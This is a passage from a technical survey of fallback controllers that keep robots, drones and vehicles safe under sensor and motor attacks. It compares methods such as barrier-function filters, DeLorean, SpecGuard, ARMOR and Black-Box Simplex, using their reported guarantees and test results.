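4. It selects the command closest to the main controller's that satisfies the barrier condition for every plausible state.

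The true state is always among the plausible ones, because one of the choices in step 1 is correct. Step 4 is a quadratic program, a type of optimisation problem that computers can solve quickly.

Tan and colleagues tested this on a simulated vehicle with eight sensors, two each for its position and speed in two directions. Three sensors gave false readings that matched a vehicle moving normally from a different starting point. The algorithm found four plausible states and could not determine which was real. It still kept the vehicle within its limits and changed the main controller's commands only when necessary.

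The method can fail if a plausible state lies outside the safe set, because the limits may then contradict each other. Suppose a robot is 2 metres from the near end of a 10-metre corridor, and a false reading places it 4 metres beyond the far end. With α at 0.5, the false position requires it to reverse at 2 metres per second or more, but the true position allows at most 1, so no command satisfies both. Tan and colleagues therefore check at the start that all plausible states are inside the safe set.

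They also derive guarantees that a designer can establish before switching the robot on, but these cover less. In their example with the same vehicle and only one attacked sensor, the guarantees limit speed but not position. The robot can check its speed against its change in position, but it has only two sensors for each position, and these can disagree by any amount.

### Avoiding full reconstruction

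The number of choices in step 1 grows very quickly. There are 56 with three attacked sensors out of eight, 462 with five out of 11, and 352,716 with ten out of 21. *Computationally Efficient Safe Control of Linear Systems under Severe Sensor Attacks* (Tan, Ong and colleagues, 2025) avoids this search by splitting the linear model into independent parts, called modes. Each sensor's past readings give a value for every mode the sensor can detect.

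In the test, 11 sensors measured a simulated system with four modes. Nine sensors could detect each mode, and five of the 11 were under attack. At least four correct sensors therefore supported the true value of each mode, so the algorithm could discard any value with less support. Five attacked sensors could give that much support to only one false value, which left at most two candidates per mode.

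Reconstructing the whole state would still mean combining the candidates from all the modes. With two candidates per mode, four modes have 16 combinations, but 30 modes have more than a billion. However, the barrier condition requires only an upper limit on how strongly the robot must correct its course, so the algorithm takes the worst candidate in each mode and adds up their effects. With 30 modes, it checks 60 candidates.

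The shortcut makes the fallback more cautious than necessary. Suppose one mode requires a correction of 1 or 3, another requires 2 or 4, and the combination of 3 and 4 is impossible because it would take more false sensors than the attacker has. The strictest possible combination requires a total correction of 5, but the shortcut adds 3 and 4 and requires 7. In the test, the main controller alone left the safe set, while the shortcut and two exact methods stayed inside. The shortcut kept further from the edge than the exact methods and changed the main controller's commands more. A designer with computing time to spare can check the combinations for a few modes and use the shortcut for the rest.

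The shortcut's proof assumes noise-free readings, but real sensors that measure the same thing never agree exactly. Tan and colleagues leave this problem to later work. Counting sensors can also be misleading, because a single acoustic tone may disturb all three gyroscopes on a drone.

### A motor under attack

*Control barrier function based attack-recovery with provable guarantees* (Garg, Sanfelice and Cardenas, 2022) considers a robot with correct sensors and an attacker who controls some of its motors. The designer has to know which motors are vulnerable, how long an attack can last and how much time passes between attacks.

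Their detector uses the barrier condition itself. It can't calculate dh/dt from the motor commands, because it doesn't know what the attacked motor is doing. It measures h twice, a short time τ apart, and divides the difference by τ:

estimated dh/dt = (h(t) − h(t − τ)) / τ

The error of this estimate is at most ητ/2, where η is the largest rate at which dh/dt can change. The detector raises an alarm if h is small and might be falling faster than the condition allows. It can raise false alarms, but under the paper's assumptions it never misses an attack that could push the robot out of the safe set. It is designed to ignore harmless attacks.

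The fallback then takes over the motors the attacker can't reach. It chooses commands that satisfy the barrier condition whatever the attacked motor does. The design doesn't detect when an attack ends, so the fallback always runs for the longest time an attack could last.

Garg and colleagues simulated a 4.5-kilogram quadrotor with one vulnerable motor. Attacks lasted up to 0.93 seconds, with at least 2.24 seconds between them. The tilt limit was about 17 degrees, and the detector began checking the tilt at about 15. The drone crashed without the detector, but with it the drone stayed within the tilt limit and close to its target height of 5 metres. Because three motors can't control everything at once, the fallback stopped controlling the heading and let the drone spin.

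An earlier design by the same group assumed that the motor was always under attack. In this simulation, it crashed the drone even without an attack. That strongly supports switching to a cautious controller only when necessary. However, if each brief attack triggers an alarm, the fallback runs for up to 0.93 of every 2.24 seconds, or 42% of the time.

The guarantee fails if an attack lasts longer than expected or reaches a second motor. It also requires that the remaining motors can counteract anything the attacked one does near the edge of the safe set. Garg and colleagues say the method's main bottleneck is finding parameters that meet this requirement.

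### A fallback built from recorded data

All of these methods need an accurate model of the robot. *A Data-Driven Safety Preserving Control Architecture for Constrained Cyber-Physical Systems* (Attar and Lucia, 2023) replaces this model with recordings of past commands and the motion that followed. Because of small disturbances, many linear models fit the same recordings, so the design accepts a command only if it is safe under every one of them.

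The main controller runs remotely, and the attacker can manipulate its network traffic in both directions. The fallback runs on the machine and reads its sensors directly. Two checks can activate the fallback. A detector next to the main controller raises an alarm if a reading is impossible under all the models. A check on the machine rejects any command that might take the machine out of the main controller's working region in the next step. An attacker can suppress the alarm but can't disable the check on the machine.

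The fallback's algorithm uses a series of nested sets of states. Set 0 is a small region around a safe resting state, and the fallback can keep the machine there indefinitely. Set 1 contains the states from which a single command leads into set 0 under every model and every permitted disturbance. Set 2 contains the states from which a single command leads into set 1 under the same conditions, and so on. A machine in set 12 therefore reaches set 0 in at most 12 steps.

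The rule for handing back control has three parts:

1. The fallback stays in control until the state is in set 0.
2. The system then ignores the detector's alarm for one step. The detector expects the result of the main controller's last command, but the machine carried out the fallback's command instead, so an alarm at this point proves nothing.
3. The check on the machine examines the main controller's new command. If it is safe, the main controller takes over. Otherwise the fallback continues.

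If the attack is still going on, the next alarm or unsafe command brings the fallback back.

Attar and Lucia tested the design on a simulated pair of connected water tanks, with one step per second and 40 nested sets. In one test, an attacker altered the commands from step 95 to step 113 and suppressed the alarm. The check on the machine activated the fallback at step 104, one step before the water levels could have left their limits. The levels reached set 0 at step 115, after the attack had ended, and the main controller resumed.

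In the other test, the attacker made a reading drift a little further from the truth at each step. The detector compares each reading with a prediction based on the previous reading, which was also false, so it didn't react for 15 steps. The fallback took over at step 110 and handed back control at step 114.

The guarantee covers any manipulation of the network traffic, including attacks that the detector misses. It does not hold if the attacker reaches the machine's own sensors or if disturbances exceed the assumed limit. A remotely operated robot could use the same architecture, but it would need much faster calculations than two slow water tanks do, and its motion is often highly nonlinear.

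### Rebuilding the state from trusted history

The methods so far keep a robot within its limits, but an operator also wants it to finish its job. PID-Piper, published in 2021 by Pattabiraman's group at the University of British Columbia, is designed to let the robot do this during sensor attacks. It uses a machine-learning model to produce motor commands that are less affected by false readings. This works when one type of sensor is attacked, but the model's errors grow when the attacker disturbs several types.

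The group's successor to PID-Piper is DeLorean. Dash, Karimibiuki and colleagues (2024), in *Diagnosis-guided Attack Recovery for Securing Robotic Vehicles from Sensor Deception Attacks*, built it to discard only the attacked sensors and replace their readings with a calculation from trusted history. It has four steps:

1. While there is no alarm, DeLorean records the robot's state in windows of 15 to 18.5 seconds, depending on the vehicle.
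2. When PID-Piper's detector raises an alarm, DeLorean identifies the attacked sensors. It looks for quantities that have twice in quick succession jumped by more than they do in normal operation.
3. It discards the current window, which the attack may have corrupted, and starts from the last state in the previous one. A model of the vehicle and the commands sent since then give the present values of the quantities that the attacked sensors measured. The other quantities still come from live sensors.
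4. A recovery controller uses this mixed state to steer the vehicle until the attack ends.

Dash and colleagues chose the window length by measuring how long a stealthy attack could stay undetected. Attacks on satellite positioning went undetected longest, for about 15 to 18 seconds. A gradually increasing attack still escaped detection for a whole window and moved a simulated drone 3.3 metres off course. The drone recovered even though its history was slightly false.

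They evaluate recovery with three measures:

- **Recovery success** is the share of missions that end within 10 metres of the destination without a crash or a stall. The threshold is twice the typical satellite positioning error of 5 metres.
- **Attitude deviation** is the root-mean-square difference in roll, pitch and yaw between a mission with recovery and an attack-free mission on the same route. Dash and colleagues rescale it to run from 0 to 1, where lower values mean a steadier vehicle.
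- **Mission delay** is the extra time the mission takes, as a percentage of its normal duration.

The table shows results from simulated missions with PID-Piper, DeLorean and an older method that drops all sensors after an alarm. In the last two columns, the older method's figure comes first and DeLorean's second.

| Sensor types attacked | Success, PID-Piper | Success, all sensors dropped | Success, DeLorean | Attitude deviation | Mission delay |
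|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 90% | 100% | 0.63 / 0.12 | 14.5% / 2.4% |
| 2 | 20% | 84% | 100% | 0.63 / 0.16 | 14.7% / 3.7% |
| 3 | 0% | 84% | 100% | 0.64 / 0.27 | 14.5% / 7.8% |
| 4 | 0% | 82% | 88% | 0.64 / 0.58 | 12.4% / 10.3% |
| 5 (all) | 0% | 82% | 82% | 0.66 / 0.66 | 12.6% / 12.6% |

DeLorean is most useful when some sensors remain intact. If one type of sensor is under attack, a 20-minute delivery would take about half a minute longer with DeLorean, and almost three minutes longer if the drone ignored all its sensors. If every type is under attack, DeLorean also ignores them all, so the results are the same.

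DeLorean succeeded in 92.5% of missions on three real drones and a ground rover, with no crashes. The failed missions ended 15.6 metres from their destination on average. In one flight where two sensor types were attacked, a drone that dropped all its sensors climbed to 18 metres instead of levelling off at 10, and landed 15 metres from its target. In a similar flight, a drone using DeLorean stayed within 1.5 metres of the planned path during take-off and landed at the destination.

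DeLorean's diagnosis also filters out false alarms. In 20 simulated flights in moderate wind without an attack, it started an unnecessary recovery in 5% of cases, compared with 15 to 20% for three simpler methods of diagnosis. Recovery increased battery drain by 14 to 22% during attacks.

The 82% success rate with no usable sensors is surprisingly high, given how quickly a drone drifts under open-loop control. One likely reason is that each attack covered at most 200 metres, so correct readings could return before the mission ended. The attacks also changed the readings in software rather than using real sound or radio signals. More importantly, success was judged by where the mission ended, and the tests had no obstacles. A drone that strayed several metres and then returned counted as a success, but in a street it might have hit a building.

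### Weaker commands instead of a switch

A robot arm can respond gradually to a suspected attack. In *From Passive Monitoring to Active Defence*, Gualandi and Papadopoulos multiply the arm's commanded acceleration by a factor that falls from 1 towards 0 as an anomaly score rises. The score compares the state estimate with a prediction that uses only the commands, so false readings don't enter the prediction directly. However, the prediction drifts, so it has to restart from the state estimate at intervals.

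The designer decides how much performance to give up in normal operation. For instance, the factor could stay at 0.9 or higher 95% of the time when there is no attack. With one possible curve, a score three times the level at which the factor falls to 0.9 would reduce the commands to 39% of their normal strength, and a score five times that level would reduce them to 7%.

In simulation, this limited how far a stealthy attacker could pull a six-jointed arm off its path. The approach avoids an abrupt switch, but weak commands aren't necessarily safe. In Gualandi and Papadopoulos's model, an arm with no commanded acceleration keeps moving at its current speed. A factor close to zero would therefore prevent the arm from braking as well as prevent the attacker from steering it. In their stability proof, they treat any factor below 1 as harmless, which seems too optimistic for such an arm.

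### A fallback for a damaged robot

An attacker who briefly controls a robot can also damage it, and a damaged robot may no longer move as the fallback's model predicts. Suppose a fallback stops a drone from 2 metres per second by braking at 2 metres per second squared, which takes 1 metre. If a torn panel catches the wind and accelerates the drone forward at 0.5 metres per second squared, stopping takes 1.33 metres. The drone would hit a wall 1.2 metres away, although the original calculation puts that state in the recoverable set.

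RSimplex handles this by estimating the extra push and cancelling it. The fallback calculates its usual command Kx and subtracts the monitor's estimate σ̂ of everything that the model doesn't explain:

u = Kx − σ̂

In the example, the fallback would brake at 2.5 instead of 2, and the drone would again stop in about 1 metre. The cancellation is never perfect, because the monitor smooths its estimate and so reacts slightly late. But Wang and colleagues prove that the real path stays within a distance ε of the path an undamaged robot would take. The designer therefore shrinks the recoverable set by ε on all sides, so a robot that starts inside the smaller set never leaves the original one.

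Allowing for more severe damage makes ε larger, and eventually the smaller set becomes empty. A faster filter reduces ε but makes the controller less stable. A designer can also prepare several fallbacks with different settings and use whichever covers the robot's current state, which enlarges the combined recoverable set.

In one simulation, a software failure fed an aircraft random commands starting at 0.25 seconds. The decision module switched to the fallback at 0.56 seconds, when the aircraft reached the edge of the smaller set. The aircraft's dynamics then changed at 1 and 2 seconds, but the fallback still brought it back to steady flight. Over 5,000 runs of another simulation, the monitor detected 99.9% of physical failures within 0.2 seconds. It missed a disturbance that oscillated 150 times a second, because its filter removes such fast changes. The edge rule would still catch such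 a failure, but the aircraft would take longer to settle.

The proof doesn't limit the strength of motor commands, so a designer has to check separately that the motors can cancel the expected damage. The proof also assumes that the sensors are correct. If an attacker falsifies a reading so that the robot seems to drift right, the monitor registers the drift as a push, and the fallback steers left to cancel a force that doesn't exist.

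### What each method guarantees

| Method | What it guarantees | When the guarantee lapses | Tested on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tan and colleagues | The robot stays in the safe set with up to s false sensors | More than s false sensors, too few sensors for each part of the motion, or no command that satisfies every limit | Simulated vehicle and random linear systems |
| Garg and colleagues | The robot stays in the safe set while an attacker controls known motors | False sensors, an unexpected motor, or an attack longer than the assumed limit | Simulated quadrotor |
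| Attar and Lucia | The machine stays within its limits under any attack on the network | An attack on the machine itself, or disturbances above the assumed limit | Simulated water tanks |
| DeLorean | No proof; 94% success in simulation and 92.5% on real vehicles | Results worsen when four or more sensor types are under attack | Simulated vehicles, three real drones and a rover |
| Gualandi and Papadopoulos | Commands keep a chosen minimum strength with a chosen probability when nobody attacks | An inaccurate model or noise estimate; no proven limit on deviation during an attack | Simulated robot arm |
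| RSimplex | The robot stays in the safe set despite faulty software and limited damage | False sensors, failed motors, or damage above the assumed limit | Simulated pendulum and aircraft |

Every method in the table has a proof except DeLorean, which is also the only one tested on real vehicles. A designer who needs both a proof and real tests would have to test one of the proven methods on a real robot, where noise and delays may break the proof's assumptions.

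None of the methods guarantees safety against an attacker who controls sensors and motors at the same time. In principle, a designer could combine the barrier methods and require each command to be safe for every plausible state and for anything the attacked motors might do. But each additional sensor or motor that the controller treats as possibly compromised rules out more commands, and Garg and colleagues' quadrotor crashed when its controller permanently treated just one motor this way.

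## Training the fallback by reinforcement learning

If a designer can't derive a fallback controller from a mathematical model, they can use reinforcement learning, in which a simulated robot practises recovering from attacks until it succeeds reliably. This method can handle complicated motion and many rules at once. However, it doesn't prove that the controller is safe, and false sensor readings can easily mislead a controller trained only on correct ones.

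### Why learn a fallback

In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions in a simulator and receives a reward, a number that is higher when an action works well. Over many attempts, it adjusts its policy, the rule that turns the robot's state into an action, to collect as much reward as possible. The designer needs a realistic simulator and a good reward, but doesn't have to work out the right response to each situation by hand.

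Training the fallback by reinforcement learning is useful when a robot has many rules to obey. In *SpecGuard*, Dash, Chan and Pattabiraman (2024) tested FTC, an earlier recovery method that ignores such rules, on a simulated drone flying in a circle at 30 metres. The drone had to avoid a no-fly area, stay within 10 metres of its route and keep above 25 metres. When they falsified its satellite position, FTC prevented a crash, but the drone left its route and entered the no-fly area. When they attacked its gyroscope, the drone dropped to 15 metres and continued at that height. Flying that low would be harmless over open ground, but in a city the drone could hit a building.

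They also object to landing as a standard response, because the drone may land somewhere dangerous or the attacker may capture it. They therefore designed their own fallback, SpecGuard, to finish the mission.

### Why false readings mislead a trained policy

A policy chooses its action from the reported state, not the real one. Suppose the earlier robot, whose speed towards a wall may be at most half the remaining distance per second, earns more reward the faster it goes. A perfectly trained policy then drives exactly at the limit. If the wall is 2 metres away but the sensor reports 2.4, the robot drives at 1.2 metres per second when the real limit is 1. A safety margin would have prevented this, but training removed it because driving slower earned less reward.

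Liu, Guo and colleagues (2022) found in *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations* that the best policies for many safety-constrained tasks fail in this way under carefully chosen false readings. One of their strongest attacks is designed to increase the robot's reward. In the wall example, the false reading makes the robot faster, so it appears more successful, and an operator who monitors only performance would notice nothing wrong.

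The usual safeguards don't help much because a false position can make a dangerous action look permitted to a control barrier function or a shield (a filter that blocks forbidden actions), as Dash, Chan and colleagues (2025) point out in *ARMOR*. Tan and colleagues' barrier method avoids this problem, but it needs a linear model and enough correct sensors.

### SpecGuard: turning rules into rewards

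Dash, Chan and Pattabiraman took 12 rules from the settings of the PX4 and ArduPilot autopilots. They wrote them in signal temporal logic, a notation for conditions that must hold over time. G means "always" and F means "at some point":

G(distance to obstacle > 5 m)

F[t₁, t₂](distance to waypoint < 5 m)

The first rule applies throughout the mission. The second requires the drone to reach a waypoint between times t₁ and t₂. Other rules require it to fly at a height of 10 to 20 metres and a speed of 5 to 12 metres per second, and to stay inside its permitted area.

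The simplest reward would be 1 for each rule the drone obeys and 0 for each it breaks. But a drone 1 metre from its route would then earn as much as one 9.9 metres away and about to cross the 10-metre boundary. SpecGuard uses graded rewards instead. For a drone x metres off its route, the reward is:

1 / (1 + e^(k(x − 10))) if x < 10, and 0 beyond that

The designer chooses k, which sets how sharply the reward falls. With k = 1, the drone earns 0.99 at 5 metres, 0.88 at 8 metres and 0.73 at 9 metres. For a drone d metres from an obstacle, the reward is:

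1 if d > 5, and 2 / (1 + e^(−k(d − 5))) − 1 below that

This second reward falls below zero when the drone gets too close to an obstacle, and approaches −1 as the drone reaches it. The total reward is the sum of the rewards from all the rules. A drone on its route but 3 metres from a tree earns 1.00 − 0.76 = 0.24 from these two rules. If it swerves until it is 6 metres from the tree and 8 metres off its route, it earns 1.88. The policy therefore learns to leave the route to avoid the tree.

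In tests of 500 missions per version, without attacks, policies trained on the simple rewards failed about 25% of the rules' test cases, while those trained on the graded rewards failed none. However, a sum of rewards expresses a preference rather than a firm limit, so the policy might break an important rule if several minor ones conflicted with it. Only testing can show how often that happens.

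### Shrinking the attacker's influence

A designer can prepare a policy for false readings by training it on them, but the number of possible false readings makes this difficult. A forged satellite signal can shift the reported position by up to 50 metres in each direction along three axes. In steps of 1 metre, that makes about a million combinations for a single moment of flight. If the error were at most 2 metres, there would be only 125.

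SpecGuard therefore reduces the error before the policy receives the data. It uses DeLorean's state reconstruction, which replaces the attacked sensor's readings with values calculated from trusted history. In ten simulated missions, the mean squared position error was 3.25 with this method, 10.33 with a noise-filtering neural network, and 18.91 with the autopilot's ordinary sensor fusion. The typical errors were therefore about 1.8, 3.2 and 4.3 metres.

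The policy then trains against a second learned program, the attack agent, which chooses which sensor to attack, how large a false offset to add to its readings and how long to apply it. The agent earns reward for disrupting the mission, staying undetected and striking at risky moments, such as near obstacles. The two programs take turns training, with one fixed while the other learns, until neither improves much. Random attacks would be easier to generate, but they would rarely be slow and stealthy or timed for the worst moment.

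State reconstruction and the learned policy are both necessary. In 1,200 missions with state reconstruction but the drone's original controller, 60.4% of the attempted rule violations succeeded. With a learned policy but no reconstruction, 67.9% succeeded. The full system reduced the success rate to 13.5%.

### Always running, or only after an alarm

Dash, Chan and Pattabiraman trained two versions, one that flies the drone all the time and one that takes over only when a detector raises an alarm.

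| | Always running | After an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Training time | about 20 hours | about 5 hours |
| Rule violations, obvious attacks | 14.8% | 13.5% |
| Rule violations, stealthy attacks | 18.7% | 14.8% |

The version that waits for an alarm trains faster because it doesn't have to learn ordinary flying. It also returned the drone to full compliance about three times as fast, but that time is counted from the moment of detection, so it leaves out any delay before the alarm. All further tests used this version.

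SpecGuard relies on a detector to detect the attack and a diagnosis system to identify the sensor whose readings must be replaced. Both come from the group's earlier work, and SpecGuard's evaluation doesn't measure how often they fail. The probability-based diagnosis by Andersson and Dán could identify the sensor instead, but it requires the rate at which the detector misses attacks, and they leave learning that rate during operation to future work.

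### Results against earlier methods

The group compared SpecGuard with five earlier recovery methods in 1,200 simulated missions each. Recovery counted as successful if the vehicle ended within 5 metres of its destination without crashing or stalling. Under obvious attacks, SpecGuard succeeded in 92.1% of missions and the others in 37.5 to 46%. Attackers caused 13.5% of the rule violations they attempted against SpecGuard and about 66 to 79% of those they attempted against the others. The next table gives the results under stealthy attacks.

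| Method | Recovery success | Rule violations |
|---|---|---|
| FTC | 17% | 90% |
| UnRocker | 17% | 86% |
| SSR | 35% | 81% |
| PID-Piper | 39.8% | 70% |
| DeLorean | 43% | 69.5% |
| SpecGuard | 90.4% | 14.8% |

DeLorean's results are much worse here than the 94% success in its own evaluation, probably because of obstacles. SpecGuard's tests took place in simulated streets, parks and factories, with trees, power lines and cranes. Collisions made up 81% of DeLorean's failures under obvious attacks and happened in about 44% of all missions. SpecGuard had no collisions, even when recovery failed. One of its missions counted as a failure because the drone landed 7 metres from its target, but it did so to keep a safe distance from two nearby obstacles.

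Dash and colleagues also report no violations of the three rules they consider critical: avoiding collisions, staying near the route and staying out of forbidden areas. However, their formulas for "avoid collisions" and "keep a distance from obstacles" are identical, yet in one test drones broke the second rule while supposedly obeying the first. The zero for collisions therefore probably means that no drone hit anything, not that all of them stayed 5 metres away from obstacles.

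SpecGuard succeeded without a collision in 90% of 20 missions on a real drone and in all 20 missions on a real rover. In one test, the rover drove straight with an obstacle along its right side while its gyroscope readings were false. It hit the obstacle after five seconds without SpecGuard but kept straight with it. The fallback used 15.3% more processor time on the drone and 13.7% more on the rover, about twice the increase with DeLorean. Most robots can handle this extra load, but the fallback is a much larger program than the simple controllers that the Simplex architecture assumes.

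The policy worked fairly well in unfamiliar surroundings. When trained only in suburbs and tested among high-rise buildings, it failed to prevent 14.6% of attempted violations under obvious attacks and 16.7% under stealthy ones.

Some limits are more serious. The main tests attacked one sensor type at a time, and simultaneous attacks on satellite positioning and the gyroscope raised violations to 24%. All attacks, including those on the real vehicles, changed the readings in software instead of using radio or sound. Two of the five competing methods, PID-Piper and DeLorean, come from the same group, so an independent comparison would be valuable. The policy outputs only directions of movement, which the autopilot converts into thrust, so it can't replace an autopilot that an intruder has taken over.

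### Learned controllers that need no alarm

A stealthy attack may never trigger an alarm, and then a fallback that waits for one is useless. In 2025 the same group returned to a controller that runs all the time. ARMOR learns to fly under false readings in three steps:

1. In the simulator, a "teacher" network receives the drone's state together with facts that a real drone never has: which sensor is under attack, by how much and for how long. It compresses all this into 20 numbers.
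2. A policy learns to fly the drone from those 20 numbers.
3. A "student" network learns to produce the same numbers from the last 200 time steps of the drone's own state data. Only the student and the policy run on the drone.

In simulation, ARMOR completed 83 to 94% of missions, depending on the attacked sensor, with no crashes. A policy trained directly against a simulated attacker completed 78 to 92%, also with no crashes. The difference was larger for unfamiliar attacks. After training only on false satellite positions, ARMOR completed 60% of missions with false gyroscope readings and never crashed, while the other policy completed none and crashed in 60%. Under stealthy attacks, ARMOR completed 80.7% of missions and the other policy 63.2%.

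These figures support running a learned controller continuously, but they don't show that ARMOR is better or worse than SpecGuard, because the simulators and attacks differed. A drone flying with ARMOR also has an unproven neural network in control at all times, so it would still need a decision module and a separate fallback for the network's mistakes.

ARMOR doesn't protect the motor commands. In *ASGARD*, Salehi and Pattabiraman (2026) simulated an attacker who overwrites commands in memory after the policy calculates them. They added a small network, the monitor, between the policy and the motors. It receives the command, a summary of the drone's recent motion and the state the drone should reach next, and outputs an estimate of the policy's original command. It does this at every step, without first checking for an attack.

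| Attacked command | ARMOR: missions completed / crashed | ASGARD: missions completed / crashed |
|---|---|---|
| Pitch (forward tilt) | 25% / 57% | 95% / 0% |
| Roll (sideways tilt) | 23% / 75% | 94% / 0% |
| Thrust | 68% / 0% | 97% / 0% |
| Gain (overall speed) | 85% / 14% | 94% / 0% |
| All four | 0% / 100% | 67% / 10% |

After training only on attacks that changed the pitch command, ASGARD still completed 77% of missions on average when the attacker changed one of the other three commands instead. But an attacker who can overwrite the monitor's output before it reaches the motors defeats the design, so that path needs the kind of isolation that ARSimplex provides. Like ARMOR, ASGARD has flown only in simulation.

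### Training for the worst case

SpecGuard, ARMOR and ASGARD all train on examples of attacks. Xu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *TCRL*, calculate the harm from the worst attack instead, without simulating a particular attacker. Their policy has to collect reward while keeping a separate safety cost below a threshold. For each state s and action a, a network estimates the worst total cost Q:

Q(s, a) = c(s, a) + γ · max Q(s′, a′)

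Here c is the immediate cost, s′ is the next state and γ is a number slightly below 1 that gives later costs less weight. The maximum covers every action a′ that an attacker could cause in s′ by falsifying the readings within a fixed range. If some false reading in that range would make the robot accelerate towards a wall, the estimate accounts for that acceleration, even if the policy would brake on a true reading.

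The attacks considered grow over time. The false offset can change only slightly in the first step, but it can change faster as it gets larger. With a first change of 1 centimetre and a growth factor of 0.1, the offset can reach 1, 2.1, 3.4, 5.1 and 7.2 centimetres in the first five steps.

Across four test tasks, the method reduced the safety cost under these attacks by a factor of up to 190 and raised the reward by a factor of up to 1.34. The factor of 190 probably comes from a task in which the cost fell almost to zero, so it is a poor guide to the typical benefit. The estimate also covers only errors up to a fixed size, which an attacker who can keep increasing the offset will eventually exceed.

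### TRACER: learning from normal driving

Another way to avoid designing a reward is to imitate good behaviour. *TRACER* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trains a fallback for cars with adaptive cruise control on examples of normal driving, generated with a standard model of how drivers follow the car ahead. One network reconstructs the true gap and speeds from the last eight readings, and a second chooses the car's next speed. The second network first trains on readings with added noise, then learns to make its choices indistinguishable from normal driving.

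Instead of residuals, its trigger checks how strongly three factors should affect the car's acceleration. In normal driving, a car accelerates more if the gap is larger or the car ahead is pulling away, and less if it is already going fast. The trigger calculates the strength of each effect from the reported gap and speeds, and starts the recovery if any of them is outside the range found in attack-free driving.

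The trigger worked in all 60 simulated attacks, ten of each of six types. For five types it took less than a tenth of a second. The sixth type made the cruise control keep using the car's speed from the moment the attack began, and there the trigger took 8.7 seconds on average. The frozen speed was almost correct at first, so the gap had to drift before anything looked abnormal. That delay would be more than a quarter of a 30-second attack, the length used in the recovery tests. Once active, TRACER kept the average error in the gap between 0.21 and 0.41 metres, depending on the attack.

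Yang and colleagues don't report a false-alarm rate, which matters for availability. They simulated six cars on a 300-metre single-lane circular road, where no car can cut in. On a real motorway, a car cutting in could push the readings outside the normal range without any attack. The trigger also checks only the reported state, so false readings that resemble ordinary driving would not activate it.

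### Black-Box Simplex: checking the plan instead of the controller

A learned fallback can't normally fill the fallback's place in the Simplex architecture, because nobody has verified it. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, remove this requirement by verifying each of the fallback's plans just before the robot uses it. Their design repeats the following steps:

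1. The main controller proposes one command.
2. The fallback writes a plan that begins with this command and then brings the robot to safety.
3. The decision module simulates the plan. It accepts the plan only if the robot stays safe throughout and would remain safe if it repeated the last command forever.
4. An accepted plan replaces the stored one. Otherwise the module keeps the stored plan.
5. The robot carries out the first command of the stored plan and deletes it from the list.

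A cart rolling towards a wall might plan to follow the main controller for one more step and then brake until it stops. If this plan would end in a collision, the cart follows the rest of its last accepted plan, which leads to a safe stop.

The robot starts with a safe plan, the rest of a safe plan is also safe, and the module replaces a plan only with another safe one. This proves that the robot stays safe even if the main controller and the fallback both produce nonsense or nothing at all. If both work well and the module recognises every safe plan, the main controller keeps full control.

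One case study simulated F-16 aircraft flying from points on a circle to the opposite side. Their fallback was a set of neural networks based on a collision-avoidance system for drones, designed mainly for encounters between two aircraft. With three aircraft, the networks alone let two come within 175 feet, well below the 500-foot threshold for a near collision. With the plan check and a required separation of 1,500 feet, the closest distance was 1,602 feet. With four aircraft, the networks alone were safe but kept the aircraft 5,342 feet apart. The checked version let them pass at 1,600 feet, so it interfered less with their routes. Fifteen aircraft also crossed safely, in a roundabout-like pattern that nobody had programmed.

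In the other case study, 12 simulated robots swapped places across a circle. The module rejected ten proposed plans, and all the robots still reached their targets without colliding.

Simulation speed limits how far ahead the system can check. The flight simulation ran 55 times faster than real time for one aircraft on a laptop, and the system made a decision every two seconds. That is enough time to simulate 110 seconds of flight for one aircraft, but only about seven seconds each for 15 aircraft if a single processor handles them one after another. If a check takes too long, the robot follows its stored plan, which is safe but interrupts the main controller.

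SpecGuard could in principle supply the plans. The module would run the learned policy in simulation, step by step, and check the resulting path. This would add the proof that SpecGuard lacks, but it would require an accurate model of the robot that runs quickly enough on board.

### Does the check survive false readings?

The simulation in step 3 starts from the robot's state estimate. If an attacker has falsified that estimate, the module's proof that a plan is safe may be correct but start from the wrong position. Mehmood and colleagues tested the check with small errors in the estimate, but did not study attacks. In their simulation, seven robots had to stay 1.7 apart, and each robot's position and speed could be wrong by 0.1. The module took about 1.5 milliseconds to calculate every state the robots could reach under the plan.

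The check therefore works with false readings if their error has a known limit, but it becomes stricter. An error of 0.1 in both position and speed grows to 0.46 over a 12-step plan lasting 3.6 seconds, so two robots need a planned separation of 2.62 instead of 1.7. A position error of several metres would probably leave no acceptable plans in a crowded space.

The guarantee no longer holds if the position error has no known limit. The 15 aircraft passed each other 1,500.5 feet apart, so an error of more than half a foot could have broken the 1,500-foot rule, although a collision would take a far larger error. An attack that shifts every aircraft's position by the same offset, like Park and Yoo's swarm attack, would not affect the check for collisions between aircraft, but it would defeat a check against buildings or no-fly areas.

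The stored plan offers some protection because it is a list of commands that needs no sensor readings. If the module stops accepting new plans as soon as a detector raises an alarm, the robot can follow the stored plan to safety even if all its sensor readings are false, provided the model is accurate enough. But the alarm has to come before the module accepts a plan based on false readings, because following that plan takes the robot off the path the older plan assumed. After a late alarm, the module could restart its calculation from the last trusted state and the commands sent since. The longer the attack went unnoticed, the larger the error margin this calculation would need, and the less likely the module would be to find a plan it can prove safe.

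## Switching over and back without destabilising the robot

A proof that the fallback is stable covers only the time after it has taken over. Repeatedly switching controllers can make a robot unstable, even if it would be stable under either controller alone. Whether this happens depends on the timing of the switches, and an attacker who can trigger or suppress an alarm partly controls that timing.

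### Two stable controllers, one unstable robot

Suppose two numbers, x₁ and x₂, describe how far a robot is from its target state, so both should be zero. Under controller A, they change as follows:

dx₁/dt = −0.1x₁ + x₂

dx₂/dt = −10x₁ − 0.1x₂

Controller B has the two large coefficients the other way round:

dx₁/dt = −0.1x₁ + 10x₂

dx₂/dt = −x₁ − 0.1x₂

In matrix form, A is [−0.1, 1; −10, −0.1] and B is [−0.1, 10; −1, −0.1]. Under either matrix alone, the state spirals around zero about once every two seconds, and the spiral shrinks by about 10% per second. But A's spiral is about three times as tall as it is wide, while B's has the opposite proportions.

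Suppose the decision module uses A whenever x₁ and x₂ have opposite signs and B whenever they have the same sign. The robot starts at x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0. In half a second, A carries the state along its tall spiral to x₂ = −3.0. Then B carries it along its wide spiral to x₁ = −9.1. The deviation has grown ninefold in one second, or half a turn, and after another second it is 82 times its original size.

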